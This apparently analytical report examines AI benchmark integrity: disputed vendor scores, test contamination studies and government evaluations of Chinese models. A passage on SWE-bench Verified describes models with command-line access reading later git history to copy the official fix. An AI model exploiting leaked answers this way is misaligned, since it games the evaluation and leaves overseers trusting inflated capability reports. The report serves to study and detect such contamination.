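OpenAI had also paid for the benchmark. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. It has the problems and their solutions, except for 50 solutions that Epoch decided to hold back. Epoch can test any company's models and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written consent to share the questions with others.

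Epoch also needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the arrangement and received it shortly before the o3 announcement. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known an AI company was paying. The Decoder reports that Epoch acknowledged OpenAI's support in a footnote to a revised version of its paper. Epoch later said it should have been more open.

OpenAI promised not to train on the problems, but only verbally. Outsiders can't easily check such a promise, and a company could keep it and still use the problems to choose between versions of a model. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, believed that OpenAI had reported its score accurately, but said Epoch could not vouch for the score until it had tested the model on the held-back problems.

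The 10% that Epoch measured is some evidence that OpenAI kept its promise. If OpenAI had trained the released o3 on the solutions it held, the model should have scored much higher. This argument doesn't apply to the preview, which was a different model.

The 50 held-back problems can reveal only heavy memorisation. If a model solves 25% of the 250 problems whose solutions OpenAI has, its score on the other 50 would have to be about 12% or lower for the difference to be statistically significant, because the standard error of that difference is about 6.7 points.

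Epoch's own tests have had faults as well. In the 2025 experiment, Epoch AI meant to run GPT-5 at high effort, but a software bug set it to medium. The corrected high-effort score, under the old token budget, was 27% instead of 25%. Epoch also estimated when it launched the benchmark that 7% of the problems contained errors. Faults of this size matter for close comparisons between models, but they can't explain the gap on o3.

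Both Epoch and ARC Prize have accepted free use of OpenAI's models for some of their tests. They still published results well below those OpenAI had announced, so the support doesn't seem to have led to favourable scores. Ownership of the questions is a more serious concern. Few outsiders would have trusted a record score from Alibaba if it had owned the problems and most of the answers, and the same caution applies to OpenAI.

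### Alibaba's Qwen3 on ARC-AGI-1

In July 2025 Alibaba released an update of Qwen3 that answers without first writing out its reasoning. In the results table that Qwen published with the weights, the model scored 41.8% on ARC-AGI. The next best model in the table, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 without reasoning, scored 30.3%.

ARC Prize tested the new Qwen3 on ARC-AGI-1 and got 11%, about 31 points below the 41.8% Alibaba reported. Epoch AI's *Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct (Jul 2025)* also lists 11% for ARC-AGI-1, and 1% for the harder ARC-AGI-2. With 100 unpublished tasks, the standard error of an 11% score is about 3 points, so the gap is far too large to be chance. In tosh's Hacker News thread, *Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507*, one commenter linked to ARC Prize's result and another replied that Alibaba had published code for reproducing its score.

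Alibaba's table lists the test only as "ARC-AGI", but the scores are a clue to which tasks the company used. ARC-AGI-1 has two public sets of 400 tasks each, and every score in the row matches a whole number of tasks out of 400, after rounding.

| Model in Alibaba's table | Score | Tasks out of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, July 2025 update | 41.8% | 167 |
| Claude Opus 4, without reasoning | 30.3% | 121 |
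| Kimi K2 | 13.3% | 53 |
| DeepSeek V3-0324 | 9.0% | 36 |
| GPT-4o | 8.8% | 35 |
| Qwen3, earlier version | 4.3% | 17 |

Six arbitrary percentages would all fit this pattern about one time in 240, so Alibaba very probably used public tasks. Any developer can download these tasks, and they may have ended up in a model's training data.

The public tasks are also easier, but not by enough to explain the gap, which is three times the 10 points ARC Prize allows between the two sets. GPT-4o scored 8.8% in Alibaba's table, and Chollet had put an earlier version at 5% in the statement Willison reproduces, so it seems to have gained little from Alibaba's choice of tasks.

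Training on the public tasks, a different prompt, or a more lenient scoring rule could produce a gap like this. One commenter in tosh's thread wondered whether Alibaba had accidentally listed its reasoning model's score. Another replied that the company had clearly attributed the figure to the version without reasoning.

ARC Prize's test could also have been faulty. Its *Official Testing Policy* allows an outside host when an open model's creator doesn't offer the model as a service, and a bad host can lower scores. But 11% is about what other models without reasoning scored at the time, so there is no particular reason to suspect a broken copy of the model.

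The other scores that outsiders checked were much closer to the ones Alibaba reported. Alibaba reported 77.5% on GPQA and 83.0% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge. Design for Online's *Qwen3 235B A22B Instruct 2507* lists 75.3% and 82.8%, which it credits to Artificial Analysis. These differences are small enough to be due to chance or ordinary differences in settings. The problem was with one row of the table, and Alibaba did not inflate its results generally.

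Alibaba's 41.8% overstated how well the model solves unfamiliar ARC puzzles, which is the skill the test is meant to measure. The figure was also an error if Alibaba's code doesn't produce it on the public tasks. OpenAI's headline score for o3 on FrontierMath was an overstatement too, but OpenAI also included a lower figure in its results. OpenAI had also let ARC Prize test the o3 preview on unpublished tasks before announcing its ARC-AGI-1 scores. Alibaba didn't specify in its table which tasks it used.

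Dataconomy's *Qwen3 235B A22B 2507 Instruct* still listed the disputed score of 41.8% in April 2026 and did not mention that the owner of the test got 11%. The page is not a careful source, since it also gives the model a GPQA score of 753%, evidently because of a lost decimal point. But people who compare models often start from pages like this one.

### GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3

In July 2026 OpenAI challenged the 7.8% score that ARC Prize had measured for GPT-5.6 Sol on the unpublished games of ARC-AGI-3. Some commentators blamed the model for the score. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called it scandalous and compared it with a human score of over 90%.

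OpenAI blamed the scaffold, because Sol's score on the public games had nearly tripled, to 38.3%, with two settings that kept its reasoning and summarized older messages. OpenAI also estimated from ARC Prize's logs that the average human tester had scored only 48%, so the settings took Sol from about a quarter of that score to about four fifths. People can solve all the games, but players lose points if they need many actions compared with a human baseline.

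The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared Sol's 38.3% with the 30.2% that Anthropic's Opus 5 had scored a few days earlier. The two scores aren't directly comparable because Opus 5 played the unpublished games under ARC Prize's official conditions, while Sol played the public games, which are harder, with settings that OpenAI chose. The Decoder also described a dispute over whether ARC Prize had connected to OpenAI's models through an older interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already offered. If it had, the two companies' models were tested under different conditions even though they used the same scaffold.

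In a response quoted by The Decoder, Chollet ruled out as unfair any scaffolds that are "custom-made to solve the benchmark or that contain knowledge about the benchmark format". He accepted general-purpose settings if the developer had not built them for this benchmark and every API customer can use them. He acknowledged that letting companies use different settings could make comparisons less even, but he considered this acceptable if testers clearly report the settings and the cost.

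OpenAI's two settings pass this test. The company uses both in ChatGPT and in its coding agent, and any customer can turn them on. It also published the 13.3% baseline on the same games, so readers could see how much the settings contributed. The dispute arose from different test conditions, and OpenAI's claim that its score had tripled was accurate. ARC Prize's 7.8% was also correct, but it underestimated what Sol could do in ordinary use.

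ARC Prize needs a rule because scores from custom scaffolds partly measure the ingenuity of the people who built them. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists several scaffolds that had reached 99% or more on the public games by the end of July 2026, when Sol had 38.3%. One, at a cost of $400, has a coding agent write a working copy of each game in Python and plan its moves there. ARC Prize also entered its own scaffold, built with as much human knowledge as possible, which scored 95.3%. ARC Prize asks for general-purpose entries, so some scaffolds on the leaderboard may satisfy Chollet's rule, but it does not normally verify scores on the public games.

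ARC Prize has since decided to report results for both its standard scaffold and the Provider Adapter, and it promises to label each result. Readers will need those labels because ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-5.6's 7.78%, from the standard scaffold, in the same column as GPT-6's 99.95%, from the Provider Adapter.

The labels also matter for comparisons between countries. In November 2026 that column listed Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72% and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09%. Among the Chinese models that ARC Prize has listed since June, only two versions of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash have a score on ARC-AGI-3, and the better one got 5.81%. GPT-6 Astra's scores on the two scaffolds were so far apart that this difference can't be treated as a gap between countries without knowing which scaffold each model used. Flash is also DeepSeek's cheaper line. The larger DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3 scored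 about 60% on ARC-AGI-2, which CAISI also uses, but have no scores on ARC-AGI-3.

ARC Prize chooses which models to score at its discretion, and it asks that commercial services have revenue of more than $10 million a month. Its policy also limits the cost of a run to $10,000. Astra's runs each cost between about $17,000 and $50,000, so the limit evidently has exceptions.

### The same tests for every model

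Artificial Analysis avoids some of these problems by running one set of tests on every model and combining the results into an Intelligence Index. It also calculates separate indexes for coding, agent tasks and mathematics. According to Design for Online, the July 2025 Qwen3 scored 25 on the Intelligence Index, 22.1 for coding, 24.3 for agent tasks and 71.7 for mathematics.

Artificial Analysis's results for single tests can be used to check a developer's claims, as they were for Qwen3 on GPQA. Its index can't be used this way because no developer's launch table contains the same mix of tests. The index also depends on which tests Artificial Analysis includes and how much weight each one gets, so an index of 25 doesn't mean that a model answered a quarter of the questions correctly on any particular test.

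People could easily mistake the index score of Meta's Muse Wonder for a failed re-run. Meta launched the model on October 12, 2026, and claimed state-of-the-art results on agent tasks. Artificial Analysis scored Muse Wonder at 44 on its Intelligence Index and, in November, scored Claude Fable 5.2 at 65. The 21-point gap is strong evidence that Fable is the better model across the tests in the index. It is much weaker evidence against Meta's claim, which concerned only agent tasks, because a model can lead on a few agent tests and still be well behind on a broad index.

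The models and dates don't match either. Meta launched two versions, and Artificial Analysis tested Muse Wonder but not the more capable Muse Wonder Full. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on November 9, four weeks after Meta made its claim, so Fable's score can't show that Meta was wrong in October. These results give no grounds for calling Meta's claim wrong or overstated. To check it, an outside group would have to run Meta's chosen agent tests on the version Meta tested and on the rival models available at the time.

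## Experiments that look for test questions in training data

Alibaba's score of 41.8% on the public ARC tasks did not show whether its model had trained on them. Researchers look for signs of such training by comparing a model's scores on old and new questions, changing details in familiar questions, or checking whether the model can recite them. Most of these experiments use mathematics, where new problems are fairly easy to write and answers are easy to check.

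### New questions written to match an old test

In 2021, OpenAI published GSM8k, a set of about 8,500 arithmetic word problems for schoolchildren. By mid-2024 the top models scored over 95% on it, and many researchers suspected that some models had been trained on the test questions. To find out, Scale AI, an American company that produces training data for AI developers, commissioned a matching set of new problems. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes how Scale made the new set.

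Scale paid people to write the problems in GSM1k and banned them from using chatbots. Each writer saw three GSM8k problems that took the same number of steps to solve, then wrote a new one that took that many steps. Another person solved each new problem without seeing the answer, and Scale discarded it if the two answers differed. That cut 2,108 problems to 1,419, and a quality audit left 1,375. Models do worse with large numbers, so Scale dropped problems until the answers were about as large as those in GSM8k. The final set has 1,205 problems. It cost about $180,000, and Scale kept it unpublished.

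Scale also checked whether the new problems were as hard as the old ones. It showed people four old problems and one new one, and they picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. Fourteen people then solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes. They averaged 4.07 old problems and 4.36 new ones, but with so few people the difference has a standard error of about 0.4, so the new set could be somewhat harder. Scale's check on GPT-2, a model older than GSM8k, is even weaker evidence, because GPT-2 solved under 1% of each set and had almost no room to do worse on harder problems.

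Models with mid-range scores are better evidence. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 76.0% on the old problems and 75.0% on the new ones, and Llama 2 70B scored 55.2% and 54.4%. If the new problems were much harder, these scores should have dropped more.

The table shows six of the models that Scale tested, including three from Chinese companies. Yi comes from 01.AI and Phi from Microsoft. Scale ran each model with two prompts, and the last column gives the drop with the second prompt.

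| Model | Country | GSM8k | GSM1k | Drop | Drop, second prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | China | 43.7 | 35.7 | 8.0 | 5.8 |
| Yi-34B-Chat | China | 68.5 | 65.0 | 3.5 | 2.2 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL | China | 18.7 | 21.7 | −3.1 | 6.4 |
| Phi-2 | US | 56.6 | 50.4 | 6.3 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | US | 75.2 | 69.0 | 6.2 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (April 2024) | US | 89.7 | 89.2 | 0.5 | 3.5 |

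Small models from both countries did worse on the new problems. The strongest American models did about as well or better, with GPT-4o losing 0.2 points and Claude 3 Opus gaining 2.2. Scale tested no Chinese model of that strength, so the experiment can't show whether the best Chinese models of 2024 would also have kept their scores.

The last column shows why any one model's drop is weak evidence of memorisation. DeepSeek's model scored 18.7% on GSM8k with the first prompt and 76.0% with the second. It probably gave its answers in a form that the scoring program missed, so its apparent gain on the new problems is not evidence for or against memorisation.

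### From two scores to an estimate of inflation

To estimate how far memorisation raised a score, subtract the new score from the old one, then subtract whatever part of the drop comes from harder questions:

inflation = (old score − new score) − extra difficulty

Extra difficulty here means the number of points that a model would lose on the new set if it had never seen either set.

Yi-6B-Chat scored 43.7% on the old set and 35.7% on the new one, a drop of 8.0 points with a standard error of about 1.9. If the two sets are equally hard, its old score was about 8 points too high. If the new set is hard enough to lower the score of a model that had not trained on the test questions by 5 points, only 3 points of Yi's drop are inflation. Ignoring the difference in difficulty would then make the other model's old score also look inflated, by 5 points. If the new set is 2 points easier, Yi's old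 score was inflated by 10 points.

A second model of about the same strength can help measure the extra difficulty of the new problems. Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, a French model, scored 42.8% on the old problems and 41.9% on the new ones, a drop of 0.9 points. Subtracting that from Yi's 8.0 leaves 7.1 points of inflation. With the second prompt, Yi lost 5.8 points and Mistral 2.7, which leaves 3.1. Each estimate has a standard error of nearly 3 points, so only the first is statistically significant. Both estimates would be too low if Mistral's score on the old problems was also inflated, which is possible because Zhang and colleagues found signs of inflation in most other Mistral models.

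The drop also doesn't show what caused the inflation. Zhang and colleagues measured the probability each model assigned to the text of the GSM8k questions, assuming that models assign higher probability to text they have trained on. Models that assigned the questions higher probability tended to have larger drops, but the correlation was only 0.36. Llemma, a mathematics model with public training data, had a barely inflated score even though its developers found a few GSM8k problems in that data. Another model, Math-Shepherd, lost 7.2 points on the new problems although it did not assign especially high probability to the old questions. Zhang and colleagues suspect that it had learned the solution steps in a later stage of training.

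### Changing the numbers or the wording

Altering old problems takes less work than writing new ones. In one GSM8k problem, James writes a 3-page letter to each of two friends twice a week, and the model has to work out how many pages he writes in a year. The answer is 3 × 2 × 2 × 52, or 624. If the letters are changed to 5 pages, the answer becomes 1,040, and a model that still answers 624 is probably repeating an answer from its training data. Some researchers write every problem in a benchmark as a formula, so that a program can fill in different numbers for each test. Others keep the numbers and reword the question to see whether the model does better with the original wording.

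According to Zhang and colleagues, earlier work that changed the numbers in problems suggested substantial contamination of MATH, a set of competition problems, even in leading models. But larger numbers can make the arithmetic harder, so the new numbers must be similar in size to the old ones. The method also misses a model that has memorised how to solve a problem, because such a model can use 5 in place of 3 without being any better at unfamiliar problems.

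### Completing a question from its opening

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested for memorised questions more directly, by giving a model the first part of a question and checking whether it could produce the rest word for word. Most of the researchers work at Fudan University in Shanghai, and they suspected Alibaba's models of having memorised test questions.

Wu and colleagues cut each question off after 80%, 60% or 40% of its text. The model continued the text by always choosing the most probable next word. A program compared the continuation with the original and checked whether the model gave the right answer, which it should rarely manage when much of the question is missing. They ran the same procedure on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which is about the same size. The table gives the share of questions each model completed exactly from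 the first 60%.

| Test | Questions | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 83 | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 100 | 0% | 0% |

AIME 2025 and this version of LiveMathBench came out after Qwen2.5, so the model could not have trained on them. The other results are convincing because Qwen could not complete these newer questions. If it were merely good at guessing how mathematics questions end, it should have completed some of them too.

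In one case, Qwen2.5-7B was given only the words "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". It correctly completed the question, which is about whether 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, and then worked out the answer, 7. Llama completed it as a different question. When given 60% of the text of each MATH-500 question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B correctly answered 53.6% of them, compared with 72.2% when given the full text.

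Exact completion shows that the model has seen the text, but not how much this raised its score. Qwen2.5-Math-7B got only 7% on the full LiveMathBench questions, but most of the drop from 72.2% must be due to harder questions, because a chat version of Llama also fell from 43.6% to 3%. DeepSeek's distilled versions of the two models, which Hugging Face re-ran, give a better idea of how much memorization helped. In DeepSeek's own results, their MATH-500 scores were less than 4 points apart. Since Llama did nearly as well without having memorized the questions, memorization probably added only a few points after distillation.

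Memorisation had a larger effect on research that used Qwen. Models can learn mathematics through reinforcement learning, in which they get a reward for each correct answer. Several groups had reported that Qwen's MATH-500 score rose even when the rewards were random or went to wrong answers. Wu and colleagues saw the same rise for Qwen but not for Llama. They then wrote a program that generates arithmetic problems from random numbers, so no one could have published them before. Only correct rewards brought steady improvement on these problems. The random rewards had apparently helped Qwen retrieve answers it had memorised and put them in the expected format. Qwen was still better than Llama on the new arithmetic, so its mathematical ability did not come only from memorisation.

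The newer Qwen3 models also completed many MATH-500 questions. The rate rose with size, from 21.8% for the 4-billion-parameter base model to 43.6% for the 14-billion-parameter base model. A base model is the version before a developer trains it to hold conversations. After that training, the 14-billion-parameter model completed only 7.4%, presumably because it had learned to answer questions instead of continuing them. A low completion rate is therefore weak evidence that a chat model never saw a test, and the method is of little use for closed models whose base versions outsiders cannot run.

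The experiment shows that the training data of Qwen, a Chinese family of models, contained much more of MATH-500 than that of Llama, an American family. Models from DeepSeek, Moonshot, OpenAI and Anthropic would each need their own test.

### Contests held after a model's training

Mathematics competitions produce new problems every year, vetted by experts. MathArena, a project of ETH Zurich and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT, tests models on these problems within hours or days of a contest. The project's first paper, *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025), tested over 50 models on 162 problems from seven competitions and compared scores on the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME.

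They used the results of human contestants to correct for differences in difficulty. Suppose that students at a certain rank solved 60% of the problems in 2024 and 50% in 2025. A model that scored 50% in 2025 should then have scored about 60% on the 2024 problems. If it scored 75%, the estimated inflation is 15 points, although its scores differ by 25. (These figures are invented.)

Many models scored 10 to 20 points higher on AIME 2024 than this method predicted, and Alibaba's QwQ-Preview-32B scored about 40 points higher. The gaps were much smaller on HMMT, a less famous contest whose problems are less likely to be in training data.

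AIME has only 30 problems a year. For a model that solves half of them, the difference between two years has a standard error of about 13 points, so an excess of 10 to 20 points is not strong evidence against a single model. Finding the excess in many models adds less evidence than it seems to, because they all took the same 60 problems, and the 2024 problems might have suited language models better than they suited students. That difference can't explain why QwQ was so far above the other models, and the smaller gaps on HMMT also suggest that contamination caused at least part of the excess. Balunovic and colleagues conclude that most leading models had some contamination from AIME 2024, so the problem was not limited to Chinese companies.

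Even new contests can include problems similar to ones already online. Balunovic and colleagues found similar versions of 8 of the 30 AIME 2025 problems, mostly the easier ones, but of only one HMMT problem. Also, a contest is new only for models that existed before it took place. GPT-5 topped MathArena's 2025 table, but OpenAI released it months after the contests, and MathArena marks such cases with a warning.

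By May 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 97% on the new editions of AIME and HMMT, so these contests could no longer distinguish between the best models. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes how MathArena added questions from recent research papers. A language model drafts a question from a paper's abstract, further checks remove questions that earlier work already answers, and a person reviews the rest. MathArena doesn't let models search the web during this test because they could find the source paper.

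Every model took the same tests, so the results allow a rough comparison between Chinese and American models. The contest column below averages four sets of problems from 2025 and early 2026. The research column covers 103 questions from papers published between January and April 2026.

| Model | Country | Contests | Research questions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | US | 92.3 | 74.1 | 18.2 |
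| Gemini 3.1 Pro | US | 85.8 | 66.4 | 19.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | US | 82.3 | 67.0 | 15.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | US | 78.3 | 58.0 | 20.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | China | 76.1 | 59.8 | 16.3 |
| Kimi K2.6 | China | 72.5 | 56.2 | 16.3 |
| Step 3.5 Flash | China | 66.1 | 45.0 | 21.1 |

All seven models did worse on the research questions, which are harder and of a different kind, so the drops don't measure score inflation. But if Chinese developers had relied more on published contest problems, their models' scores should have dropped more. The average drop was 18.3 points for the American models and 17.9 for the Chinese ones. With about 100 research questions, each model's score has a standard error of 4 to 5 points, so a small difference between the countries could have gone undetected.

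*Beyond Benchmarks* also states that before MathArena releases its own results, it reproduces the developer's published results where possible, much as CAISI does, and explains or resolves any discrepancy.

### SWE-bench Verified and the repository's history

A model can also find the answers during the test. Epoch AI explains that programmers have already fixed the bugs in SWE-bench Verified. The model gets the project's files from before the fix, but not the fix itself or the tests written for it. However, these projects use Git, which records every change, and some copies of the test environment included changes made after the bug report. A model with access to the command line could look up the fix and copy it. Epoch AI prevents this by deleting the later history and cutting off network access.

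IQuestLab made this mistake with its IQuest-Coder model in early 2026. A news item, *IQuest-Coder-V1*, identifies the company as the AI research division of Ubiquant, a Beijing hedge fund. IQuestLab first reported a score of 81.4%, slightly above the best at the time. A technical review, also called *IQuest-Coder-V1*, reports that the company had used outdated copies of the test environment, in which the model could access later changes. IQuestLab retested the model in the official environment and published a corrected score of 76.2%.

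The 5.2-point difference equals 26 tasks. Some of it may be due to chance, since Bjarnason and colleagues found that single runs on this test can differ by 2 to 6 points. The first score was an error, and there is no sign that the company planned it. An outsider who re-ran the model in the same faulty environment would probably have confirmed the inflated score.

### OpenAI's case against SWE-bench Verified

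OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in 2024 as a cleaned-up version of an older test. In February 2026 it announced that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) cites faulty tasks and contamination as the reasons.

OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in about 82 of them (59.4%). In some, the automatic tests checked for details that the bug description never mentioned. One task required a function named "get_annotation", so a correct fix with any other name would fail. A model that failed all 82 faulty tasks and solved everything else would score 83.6%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, which left little room for honest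 improvement.

The faulty tasks also helped expose contamination, because a model is unlikely to guess a hidden detail. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter that the bug description did not clearly ask for, and GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that the parameter had appeared in about version 4.1 of the software. If all 31 solutions came from memory, they added 6.2 points to the model's score. The inflation could be smaller if some were good guesses, or larger if memory also helped with ordinary tasks.

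OpenAI then looked for memorised fixes in GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. For each task, GPT-5 had 15 turns to draw out what the model had memorised. GPT-5 had access to the human fix, so a separate model checked that it had not revealed too much. All three models reproduced the fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Claude named the file and the function, and quoted a programmer's comment word for word. Given only a task's identification number, Gemini reproduced details of the description and the fix, including line numbers.

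OpenAI doesn't report how many tasks each model memorized, so the three can't be ranked. It also didn't test any Chinese models, which may well have been trained on the same bug reports and fixes, since these are as easy to download in China as in the United States. Two months later, DeepSeek still included SWE-bench Verified in its launch table for V4 Pro. CAISI also kept running it, alongside tests such as PortBench, whose tasks are unpublished.

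OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. The same procedure found some contamination there too, but it was rarer and milder, and no model reproduced a complete fix from memory.

### A Google model that knew the ARC colours

A model can't memorise unpublished questions, but it can still be trained on similar ones. ARC Prize (2025) found evidence of this when it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC puzzles are grids in which each number from 0 to 9 stands for a colour. ARC Prize's prompt showed the grids only as numbers and mentioned neither colours nor ARC, but the model's reasoning still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which matches ARC's colour code.

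The model had evidently seen a good deal of ARC material. ARC Prize publishes hundreds of training tasks so that people and models can learn the format, and using them breaks no rule. But Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) argue in *ARC Prize 2025* that if the unpublished tasks closely resemble the public ones, a model with enough practice can do well without being equally good at unfamiliar problems. They believe this has happened with both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, but they can't say how many points this has added to scores. ARC-AGI-3 switched from grid puzzles to games partly for this reason.

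ARC Prize gives this evidence for only one model, from Google. Many Chinese open-weight models show their full reasoning, so anyone could check whether they also use the ARC colours.

### Accidental exposure and deliberate training

Test questions can end up in a model's training data without anyone at the company intending it. Developers train on huge collections of web pages and code, which often include benchmark problems with their solutions. Wu and colleagues think this is the likely explanation for Qwen's answers to partial questions, which often came with orderly reasoning and even working Python code, as if the model had been trained on worked solutions. Developers commonly remove training text that shares long runs of words with a benchmark, but this can miss reworded or translated copies.

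The evidence from these studies supports exposure to test questions in both Chinese and American models, but not deliberate training, in which a company adds the questions to raise its score. Training files, internal messages or staff testimony could prove intent, but none of the studies has such evidence. A model's behaviour alone usually can't reveal why a question was in its training data. ARC Prize states that it cannot tell whether the exposure it found was incidental or intentional.

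Companies can also tailor a model to a test without training on its questions, either by collecting training material that closely resembles them or by trying many versions of the model and releasing the one that scores best. Zhang and colleagues came closest to alleging this. They tested some little-known models near the top of a public leaderboard, found that many did much worse on GSM1k, and concluded that these were mainly cases of gaming GSM8k.

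These methods are better at catching carelessness than deliberate cheating. A company that wanted to hide its training on a test could reword every question, and its model would then fail to complete the originals. Testing the model on new questions would still expose the company, because the model's score would fall. Developers are much better placed to check, since they can search their training data for the questions before they publish a score. Llemma's developers did this and reported what they found, and anyone can repeat the search because their data is public.

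## American and British government tests of Chinese models

CAISI published five evaluations of Chinese models between September 2025 and July 2026, the last one jointly with UK AISI. It does not appear to have published another by early December 2026. In all five evaluations, the Chinese models trailed the best American ones. The gap was small on science questions and school mathematics contests, and large on hacking, abstract puzzles and an unpublished programming test.

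### DeepSeek and Kimi in 2025

President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models and publish the results. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarises the first evaluation, from September 2025, which compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model beat DeepSeek's best, V3.1, on almost every benchmark. The gap was largest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks. MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags* quotes CAISI's warning that its measurements "are known to have methodological limitations".

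In December CAISI published its results for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking alongside the earlier models' scores. CVE-Bench and Cybench test hacking skills. MMLU-Pro and MMMLU test broad knowledge, which MMMLU does in many languages. The last two rows cover high-school contest mathematics.

| Benchmark | GPT-5 | DeepSeek V3.1 | Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench | 65.6 | 36.7 | 50.5 |
| Cybench | 73.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
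| SWE-bench Verified | 63.0 | 54.8 | 56.2 |
| MMLU-Pro | 89.8 | 89.0 | 89.3 |
| MMMLU | 87.7 | 82.2 | 83.2 |
| GPQA | 86.9 | 79.3 | 83.8 |
| SMT 2025 | 91.8 | 86.2 | 93.1 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | 91.9 | 77.6 | 84.3 |

K2 Thinking was half a point behind GPT-5 on MMLU-Pro and slightly ahead on SMT, but 33.5 points behind on Cybench. CAISI judged it the most capable Chinese model so far, but only a modest improvement on V3.1. "Modest" describes the knowledge and software scores better than the mathematics scores, which rose by about 7 points, or the CVE-Bench score, which rose by nearly 14.

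In *Latest open artifacts (#15)*, an issue of a newsletter on open models, Lambert and Brand (2025) objected that CAISI had understated DeepSeek's performance. They found CAISI's knowledge scores close to DeepSeek's own, but its SWE-bench Verified scores far too low because of a weak scaffold. The scaffold lowered GPT-5's score as well, and GPT-5's lead over V3.1 was similar on both sets of figures, at 8.9 points on the developers' and 8.2 on CAISI's. The objection is stronger for K2 Thinking, which trailed GPT-5 by 3.6 points on the developers' figures and 6.8 on CAISI's.

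### DeepSeek V4 Pro

DeepSeek released a preview of V4 Pro in April 2026. CAISI concluded that, on DeepSeek's own data, the model was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. On CAISI's tests, it was level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

CAISI inferred the two-month figure from DeepSeek's results table. DeepSeek's own estimate of the gap is larger. In its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), it estimates that V4 Pro trails the best models in reasoning by about 3 to 6 months. It describes V4 Pro as slightly worse than the leading closed models on public agent benchmarks, and as approaching Opus 4.5, then five months old, in an internal evaluation. The actual disagreement is therefore between estimates of 3 to 6 months and 8 months.

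DeepSeek's table of results makes V4 Pro look stronger than its text does, partly because the table includes many tests of mathematics and short programming problems. According to *Model Drop*, a newsletter post on the release, DeepSeek reported 93.5% on the programming test LiveCodeBench, compared with 88.8% for Opus 4.6. On a set of Olympiad mathematics questions, it reported 89.8%, compared with 75.3% for Opus 4.6. DeepSeek also published less favorable results, including on SimpleQA-Verified, a test of factual recall, where V4 Pro scored 57.9% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 75.6%.

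CAISI ran nine benchmarks. The table gives its scores for V4 Pro, three American models, and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which CAISI tested two months later on eight of the nine.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 | 39 |
| PortBench (software) | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 | 42 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 79 | 63 | – | 46 | – |
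| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 | 75 |
| FrontierScience | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 | 75 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 | 91 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 100 | 92 | 90 | 97 | 99 |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96 | 95 | 93 | 96 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 99 | 94 | 92 | 96 | 98 |

On science and mathematics, V4 Pro was within 6 points of GPT-5.5 and often ahead of Opus 4.6. It was 33 to 39 points behind GPT-5.5 in the first three rows of the table.

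PortBench is CAISI's own test. The model gets a working command-line program in one programming language and has to rewrite it in another. CAISI then runs hidden tests on the new version, and the score is the share that pass. CAISI has never published the tasks. V4 Pro's score has a standard error of 5.4 points and GPT-5.5's has one of 2.6, so the 34-point gap between them has a standard error of about 6 points and is too large to be due to chance.

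CAISI also has 2025 scores for GPT-5 on four of these benchmarks, and V4 Pro scored higher on all four: 90% against 86.9% on GPQA, 74% against 63.0% on SWE-bench Verified, 96% against 91.8% on SMT and 97% against 91.9% on OTIS-AIME. Unless CAISI's settings changed a good deal between the two evaluations, V4 Pro must have done worse than GPT-5 on some of the other tests to come out level with it overall, so the eight-month lag must come largely from the hacking tests, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2.

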